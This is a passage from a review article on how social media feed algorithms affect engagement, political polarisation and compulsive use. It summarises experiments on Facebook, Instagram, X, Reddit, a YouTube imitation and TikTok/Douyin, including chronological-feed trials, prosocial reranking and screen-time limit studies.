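| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but this was not true of their replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

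Epstein and colleagues suggest that there is a feedback loop like the one in the allotment example. When someone argues with a post they object to, the system counts the reply as interest and ranks similar posts higher, which gives the person more to argue with.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded responses, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave them up to 27 times the weight of likes. At that ratio, if all the other responses are treated as likes, replies account for about two thirds of the total weight. With X's weights from August 2026, which count a reply as ten likes, their share is still about 42%.

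Other research confirms that people often respond to political posts they oppose. When Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz paid to show political posts to over half a million Americans on Facebook, people were more likely to engage with causes they opposed, according to ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*. Conservatives, for example, engaged more with posts supporting gun control than with posts against it. Mochon says in PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* that in some cases people were four times more likely to engage with the side they disagreed with.

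The best evidence that X's system responded to such replies comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier added this was no longer true. In July 2026 X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This boost is probably the higher reply weight for mutual followers in the August code. The change makes sense because a reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation, but Bier gave no data on the result.

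The audit gives only weak support for the loop. It recorded 961 responses from 149 people, so 6.8% is about 65 replies. People wrote them after the extension had collected their feeds, so the replies can't have caused the ranking that the study measured. At most, they show the kind of reply that people had probably been writing before.

The gap between the parties may also have a simpler cause. The study appears to apply the same estimates of what the feed promotes to every user. If so, Democrats would score lower because X favours posts about tradition and security, values they tend to care less about, even if no user's replies had affected that user's own feed. Epstein told 404 Media that there might just be more right-wing content on X. The article in Stuff calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the paper says that future work must test the mechanism causally.

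What a feed shows depends heavily on which behaviour the company counts. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built an imitation social network and filled it with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts. Participants had two minutes to scroll, and could like a post, share it or click "Read more" to see the rest. In one British and three American studies, people's politics were much more closely related to what they liked and shared than to what they opened to read. A system that learns mainly from likes would therefore tend to show people posts from their own side, while one that learns from reading would show a wider mix. One that learns from replies might show them the posts they most want to argue with.

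### Ranking by stated preference

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this using posts their participants had already rated. Each post scored 1 if the participant wanted such posts, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

In a second version, the researchers took half a point off any post that was hostile to its author's political opponents. A hostile post that the reader wanted then scored 0.5, below wanted posts that weren't hostile but above anything the reader was indifferent to. The first four rows of the table compare each feed with the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

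| | Engagement ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Share of political posts that attack the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

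Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and made readers happier. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping posts that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed as common as before because readers didn't mind them. This feed also had a larger share of political posts from the reader's own side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either real feed. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement feed in how readers felt about the two sides.

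Engagement ranking doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning users saw, from 8% in their newest-first feeds to 16%. (For right-leaning users, 21% of political posts leaned left in both feeds.) It also made left-leaning users' feeds angrier. Both changes may partly have happened because these users replied to posts from the other side. A company that removed the posts they didn't want would reduce the anger, but it would also remove some of the few right-leaning posts they saw, which can make a filter bubble worse.

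The version with the penalty largely avoided this problem. It halved attacks on users' opponents without showing users more posts from their own side than the real feeds did. It also satisfied their stated preferences just as well, because it could replace one post they wanted with another. However, users had not asked for the penalty, so someone at the company would have to decide that hostility is bad even when users are happy to see it, a kind of judgement that engineers avoid by appealing to revealed preference.

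Both versions chose from fewer than twenty posts, about half of which came from the engagement ranking, so it isn't surprising that the first was still slightly angrier than the newest-first feed. With millions of posts to choose from, a company might find polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome. The result may also be specific to politics. An earlier study of Facebook, which defined people's own group by race or religion, found that ranking by stated preference showed them less of that group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than a preference for one's own race or religion, so asking people to reflect does not reduce it.

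People can also state more general wishes. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight their feed should give to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that such feeds could produce "value echo chambers", but suspected that many people would ask for variety if they stopped to think about it.

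The wording of the question probably matters as well. Someone can want to see attacks on their opponents while wishing they didn't. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but with the second kind they felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service. Milli and colleagues asked only whether people wanted to see such posts, so a feed based on what users ideally wanted might have included fewer attacks.

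Neither audit followed people for long enough to show whether the feed had a lasting effect on them. Reading a post may make someone think worse of their opponents for only a few hours, or the effect may build up over hundreds of posts. To test this, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and measure their attitudes afterwards.

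## Experiments that change the feed: effects on political attitudes

Researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and tested recommendations on an imitation of YouTube. Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and how warmly they feel towards the other. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 20 has a gap of 60.

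Most of the experiments found no change in this gap, and the rest found a change of about two degrees at most. One found that a feed had changed people's opinions on several issues but not the gap.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with American users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of these users a chronological feed for three months, from 24 September to 23 December. The others kept the usual ranked feed.

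People who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. This is probably because keen users were more likely to volunteer. People with the chronological feed spent 37% more time than the average user, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the uncivil content people saw, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds.

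Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. They suggested that three months might be too short to produce an effect. They also pointed out that the chronological group's friends still had ranked feeds, which would have influenced what those friends shared.

Two other Facebook trials kept the ranking but changed what it could show. One removed every reshared post, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but again had no detectable effect on polarisation. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), targeted echo chambers. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning, and estimated the leaning of Pages and groups from their audiences. For about half of the 23,377 participants,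 it then lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, Pages and groups on the participant's own side, including non-political posts.

| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From the other side | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | (baseline) |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | None detected |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | None detected |
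| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | None detected |

With like-minded sources pushed down the feed, a typical participant saw 92 posts a day from them instead of 143. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5% of other people. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as strong conservatives and people with little political knowledge, and found no significant effects.

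The treatment may have been weaker than it looks. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, pushing down like-minded sources would have cut like-minded political posts from about ten a day to about six. Participants responded more often to each like-minded post they still saw. People also hear about politics from friends, television and other websites, especially during a presidential election.

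Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing exposure to one-sided content may not have the opposite effect of reducing it. For ethical reasons, they did not make anyone's feed more one-sided, so they could not test whether doing so polarises people. They also could not undo any effects of participants' earlier years on Facebook, although they found no sign that the experiment affected newer and long-time users differently.

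Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project. The company could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

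### A baseline that changed halfway through

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election, which were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Because of these changes, the chronological-feed study spent part of the experiment comparing the chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked one, and it did not report them.

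Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on how often people saw news from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than at other times. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

The size of that part can be estimated roughly. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall from 3 November onwards and had no effect on chronological feeds, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less over the three months. The true figure is uncertain, partly because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently, but the emergency changes seem to account for only some of the ranked feed's advantage.

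Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the system changed during the experiment without readers knowing. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) called for more information about them. Some Facebook employees have claimed that the company ended the measures for the sake of growth.

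The criticism could also apply to the findings on attitudes, since a feed under emergency measures may polarise people less than an ordinary one. But a drop in misinformation alone probably doesn't explain those findings. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a trial that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. The trial found no measurable effect on false beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. A temporary fall of 24% in such content is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The emergency measures might still have changed attitudes through other kinds of content.

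The project also led to a dispute over whether Facebook's ranking separates liberals from conservatives. González-Bailón and colleagues examined political news seen by 208 million users and found that liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in what they saw than in what they could have seen, which they attributed partly to the algorithm. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replied that ranking did not increase segregation overall in that sample and period. The chronological-feed trial gives the letter some support, because people saw about 2.6 times as much from like-minded sources as from the other side whether their feed was ranked or chronological. But that figure covers all posts, not just the political news in dispute.

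### Four experiments on an imitation of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site so they wouldn't have to depend on a company. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, but the researchers controlled the mix. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

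In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from a menu of four. They could watch up to five videos and had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. Some people got balanced menus, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted menus, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one chosen at random. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

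Compared with balanced menus, the slanted menus raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by six percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Slanted menus also affected how long some moderates watched. Those who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another. These are large differences for sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

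Opinions hardly moved on Liu and colleagues' scale, which ran from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Their experiments could reliably detect changes of between 0.02 and 0.04. The only significant effects came in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted menus moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Both shifts are in the direction the filter-bubble theory predicts, but neither appeared in the second experiment, which was on the same issue.

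The starting video had a clearer effect than the menus. Among moderates shown slanted menus, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the lack of a consistent effect from the menus more informative.

The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing 1,032 participants a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no additional effect on opinions.

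This evidence covers only a single session on one familiar issue. Unlike YouTube, the site did not use people's viewing histories, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects that take months or are confined to a small, susceptible group. They had trouble finding enough participants even for sessions this short. They cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

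### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta trial started with a ranked feed, so the trial could only measure the effect of removing it. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could test the effects of both adding and removing the ranked feed without the company's help.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov. About three quarters were already using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks during one summer. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

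| Share of participants | Kept chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Kept ranked feed | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

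Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on each of the political questions in the table. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration, inflation and crime. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither change affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

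The group that switched off was about three times as large as the group that switched on, so a reversal of similar size would have been easy to detect. The estimated change on the overall index for the group that switched off was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction and not distinguishable from zero.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, much as in Milli and colleagues' audit.

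The opinion changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, yet the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Replacing journalists' posts with activists' posts may have affected them more than the change in political balance, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Why switching off may change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts that people follow. Suppose someone with a chronological feed switches to "For You" in July, keeps seeing posts by a conservative activist, and follows the activist's account. If they switch back in September, the algorithm stops recommending posts, but they still see the activist's posts because they follow the account. Someone who has used "For You" for years will have followed many accounts this way, so their chronological feed will include many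 posts from accounts they found through the algorithm.

The data fit this account. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, while those who switched it off did not unfollow them to any measurable extent. At the end of the study, the chronological feed of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feed of people who had never left the chronological setting. That comparison relies on the small number of participants who were still running the extension.

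But followed accounts can't easily explain the whole change in opinion. About one extra person in 27 followed a conservative account after switching on the algorithm, whereas one in 18 changed their view of the Trump investigations and one in 13 their view of Ukraine's president. Some people probably changed their minds after seeing recommended posts, without following anyone new. No one in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the claim that the effect would last is an inference.

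The results might also reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Those with the chronological feed had chosen it, and were on average slightly older and better educated. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed might also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

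If the explanation is right, the Facebook trial cannot rule out that the algorithm had influenced users earlier, because it took the algorithm away from people who had long been using the site. Consistent with this, the share of like-minded content fell only from 53.7% to 48.1% in the chronological feed. Most of what made the feed one-sided came from the people and Pages that users already followed, whatever had led them to follow those accounts.

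The explanation works less well for the other Facebook trial. Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from like-minded friends and Pages that people already followed, and attitudes did not change. Perhaps opinions last after the posts that formed them have gone, or perhaps Facebook had little influence on them to begin with. X is also a more political platform, its ranking changes with its owner's priorities, and the X experiment measured opinions about current events, which probably change more easily than party loyalty. The X result is a reason not to treat the Facebook trials as proof that ranking has no effect on attitudes, but it does not show that Facebook's ranking affected them.

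### Moving hostile posts down

All the earlier experiments on real platforms had left affective polarisation unchanged. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a more targeted change on X, using a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. After ten days, showing people fewer of these posts had reduced polarisation by 2.1 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

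Stray and colleagues tested whether such an effect would last for months and appear on other platforms. They chose two algorithms themselves and three through a competition among researchers. Their extension collected the posts that Facebook, Reddit or X had selected for a participant, sent them to a server that reordered, removed or added posts, and displayed the result. A control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so that both groups waited equally long for their feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election.

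| Algorithm | What it did | People | Fall in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | 1,400 | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones showing liberals or conservatives taking unexpected positions | 1,391 | Not significant |
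| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Added reliable news from across the political spectrum | 1,444 | 0.044 standard deviations |

Another 2,729 people were in the control group. On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past only about 1% of other people. The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the average American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the reduction equals around two and a half years of growth.

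The gap narrowed partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The algorithms had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other party or well-being. Even the algorithm that added news did not make people measurably better informed.

The algorithms cut time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds. The increase implies that X's existing ranking did not maximise the time people spent on the site. The results suggest that a company may be able to reduce hostility without losing its audience, though the changes in time were very small.

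Reports of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both replaced or diluted content from accounts people had chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. The algorithm that moved insults and outrage down did not significantly reduce positive experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. However, the trial could not show that it reduced polarisation more than the version that only moved constructive posts up.

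The main weakness is that many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Similar proportions left each group, so the dropouts probably did not create the difference between groups, but those who stayed may not represent users in general. The polarisation result is also only just statistically significant, and the study had ten primary outcomes. Even if none of the algorithms had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

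The rest of the evidence makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and their average is close to the results of Piccardi and colleagues and of an earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side and found a fall of about one degree. Other methods reduce polarisation more, by an average of 5.4 degrees in a recent review. But most consist of a single session and it is unclear how long their effects last, whereas a ranking change can run indefinitely.

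These small effects do not flatly contradict the earlier null results. Seven of the eight estimates in Nyhan and colleagues' trial were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and 0.03 is about the size of the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their trial was probably sensitive enough to detect a change of that size in affective polarisation, so it may matter that the two trials altered different things. Pushing down like-minded sources reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas the later trials targeted hostile posts or added material that the feed would not have shown.

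### What a small average can hide

An average fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that the gap fell by 1.5 degrees for everyone, or that it fell by 30 degrees for 5% of people and did not change for the rest. The second possibility would matter more to anyone worried about political violence.

Researchers look for such differences by testing subgroups, but this works only if they know which people to compare. Nyhan and colleagues' 272 tests make it unlikely that, for instance, conservatives and liberals reacted very differently to that trial, but the tests could miss an effect on a few lonely or angry people scattered through every group. In Chen and colleagues' study, the heaviest viewers of extremist channels were only 0.6% of participants. The same share of a trial with 9,386 people would be 56 people, spread across six groups.

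Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If a feed pushed liberals to the left and conservatives to the right by the same amount, the average opinion would not change, but a measure of polarisation would detect the shift. X's algorithm had nearly the reverse effect. It moved some people's opinions in one direction without widening the gap in how they felt about the parties, so a study that measured only that gap, known as affective polarisation, would have missed the shift in opinion.

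Some participants also received less than the full treatment. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so more than two thirds of what some participants saw was unaltered. On X, about 15% of participants said they had not consistently kept to their assigned feed. Both problems would normally make effects look smaller than they are.

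A feed could have a small average effect and still matter, either because it changes a few people a great deal or because small shifts add up across a large electorate, though none of this establishes that large effects exist. In the experiment on X, for example, about one in 18 of the people who switched the algorithm on took a different view of a major political question after seven weeks.

### Ranking also changes what people post

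Every trial described here changed what some people saw but not the supply of posts. Ranking also influences what people write, as it did for the Fox News team that tried to attract comments. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this effect could be serious even if ranked feeds rarely persuade anyone in the short term. The article is a commentary and does not measure the effect.

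These trials can't detect the effect because they changed too few people's feeds to give anyone a reason to change their posts. About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020, and roughly 11,700 of them had their like-minded sources pushed down. A politician with 100,000 American followers would have had about five followers in that group.

The control group does not help, because both groups see posts written by people who have already adapted to the ranking. Suppose that 10% of posts are jibes before a platform introduces ranking, and that ranking doubles the share of jibes in a feed. People notice that jibes do well and write more of them, until 20% of all posts are jibes. (These figures are invented.)

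| | Jibes in a chronological feed | Jibes in a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before people adapt | 10% | 20% |
| After people adapt | 20% | 40% |

A trial run after people have adapted to ranking would compare a chronological feed containing 20% jibes with a ranked feed containing 40%, and find that ranking adds 20 percentage points. The platform's decision to use ranking has actually added 30, because the figure would be 10% if the platform had always been chronological. The trial would therefore also overstate the share of jibes on an always-chronological platform by a factor of two.

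Milli and colleagues make the same point about the Facebook trial, using the economists' term "general equilibrium" for effects that appear only after everyone has adjusted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has this limit, since they took YouTube's existing videos as given.

Trials may understate the effect of algorithms meant to reduce hostility. If a platform used such an algorithm for everybody, people who write insults would reach fewer readers and might write fewer insults. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger fall in polarisation than their trial found. They also cite research in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising content, which would spread the benefit further. The prediction is plausible but untested, and some people might instead learn to write attacks that the software classifies as compassionate or well reasoned.

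To measure these effects, an experiment would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, including the people who write most of the posts. It would then have to track what those people wrote and what their readers came to believe.

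## Compulsive use: experiments, company documents and legal cases

In the 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues, replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed cut the time users spent on Facebook by about a fifth. Users may have missed that time or been glad to have it back, and researchers can't tell which without finding out how long users would have chosen to stay.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) divides compulsive use into two parts that an experiment can measure. Habit means that using something now makes a person use more of it later. A self-control problem means that a person uses more of it than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone can be harmless, as when someone finds good channels on YouTube and watches more the next month. Combined with a self-control problem, it makes the overuse grow.

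### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The economists tracked the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Without habit, their use would have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

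To measure self-control, the researchers let a separately chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some people could extend a limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Participants earned nothing by setting limits, but 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to restrict their use at the end. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which people who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to do.

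The surveys helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers think the feature would have had less effect without this help. Participants spent about half of the saved time on other apps on the same phone.

Participants also predicted their own use fairly accurately. The control group underestimated its use over the following three weeks by only about 4%. This gives some support to the defence of engagement based on return visits.

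### How 16% became 31%

The experiment's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit that raises current use and fades with time. Allcott and colleagues estimate from the 56, 19 and 12 minutes that an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Continuing the series gives a total of about 0.49 minutes.

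In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If people kept to them, their habit would weaken and their use would fall further, until the total reduction *D* satisfied:

*D* = 24.3 + 0.49 × *D*

This makes *D* about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

The experiment did not show this growth. The same estimates implied that the effect of the limits would rise to about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly and was 19 minutes in the final week. The authors acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habit responds differently to payments and to limits. The 31% is therefore a projection, unlike the measured 16%. The projection is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although people often extended them. Most of the paper's alternative estimates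 are higher.

The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that it is less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They value the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a service and still be better off with it than without it.

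The participants were all adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. It also did not test the effect of ranking. The limits closed apps regardless of how they ordered posts, and 44 of the 153 minutes were spent in web browsers, which have no feed of their own. People can also spend longer than they intend on search engines or messages from friends.

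### Leaving a platform

Other trials have paid people to leave a platform altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which was part of the collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to do so for one week. Paying both groups to leave reduced the chance that their results would differ just because one group expected to feel better.

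Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 2% of other people. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The effects appeared larger for Facebook users over 35 and for women under 25 on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

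These effects are small. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in a review the paper cites improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. But people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The trial therefore mainly compared one app with others and can't show what would happen if people put their phones down.

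The experiment also changed one person's use while their friends stayed online. Research by Bursztyn and colleagues, described in the 2026 brief, found that people gain from social media when they consider only their own account, but that the result turns negative after counting the cost to people who don't use it. Some users stay mainly because everyone else does. Paying one person to leave doesn't remove that pressure and may add to their sense of missing out.

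Deactivating an account removes the feed along with messages, photographs and comparisons with other people, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. Facebook's early history suggests that ranking isn't necessary for harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it reached their colleges in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues point out that the site had no news feed then.

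### Changing the feed instead of the hours

University of Washington researchers used donated records to show that TikTok users' average daily time on the app rose from about 29 minutes on their first day to 50 minutes by day 120 (UW News, 2024). Habit, better personalisation or growing enjoyment might explain the increase. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the feed.

European law has made it easier to study what happens when personalisation is switched off. In August 2023, TikTok announced that users in the European Union would be able to turn it off and see generally popular videos instead (Tubefilter, 2023). *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people that used this setting. Switching personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use, but had no measurable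 effect on mental health or affective polarisation.

A smaller study, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), followed 88 TikTok users through a week with the normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and controlled their use better, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the drop in use may have come from a week of filling in daily surveys and sending in screenshots of their usage.

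The loss of enjoyment makes both results harder to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session gets shorter if the content becomes less moreish or if it stops being interesting sooner, and only the first is sure to help the user. A feed of generally popular videos probably changes both. The improvement in self-control and the fall in problematic use suggest that people had not wanted to spend some of the time they gave up. But people who are bored by an app also have fewer chances to lose control of their use.

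*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid people either to switch off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had switched off personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, thought less of it and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app went back to their usual level of use, which fits poorly with the American payment experiment. Their mental health was also worse, which surprised the researchers. Gao (2025) registered a further trial, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, which compares logging out with abstaining and collects screen-time records.

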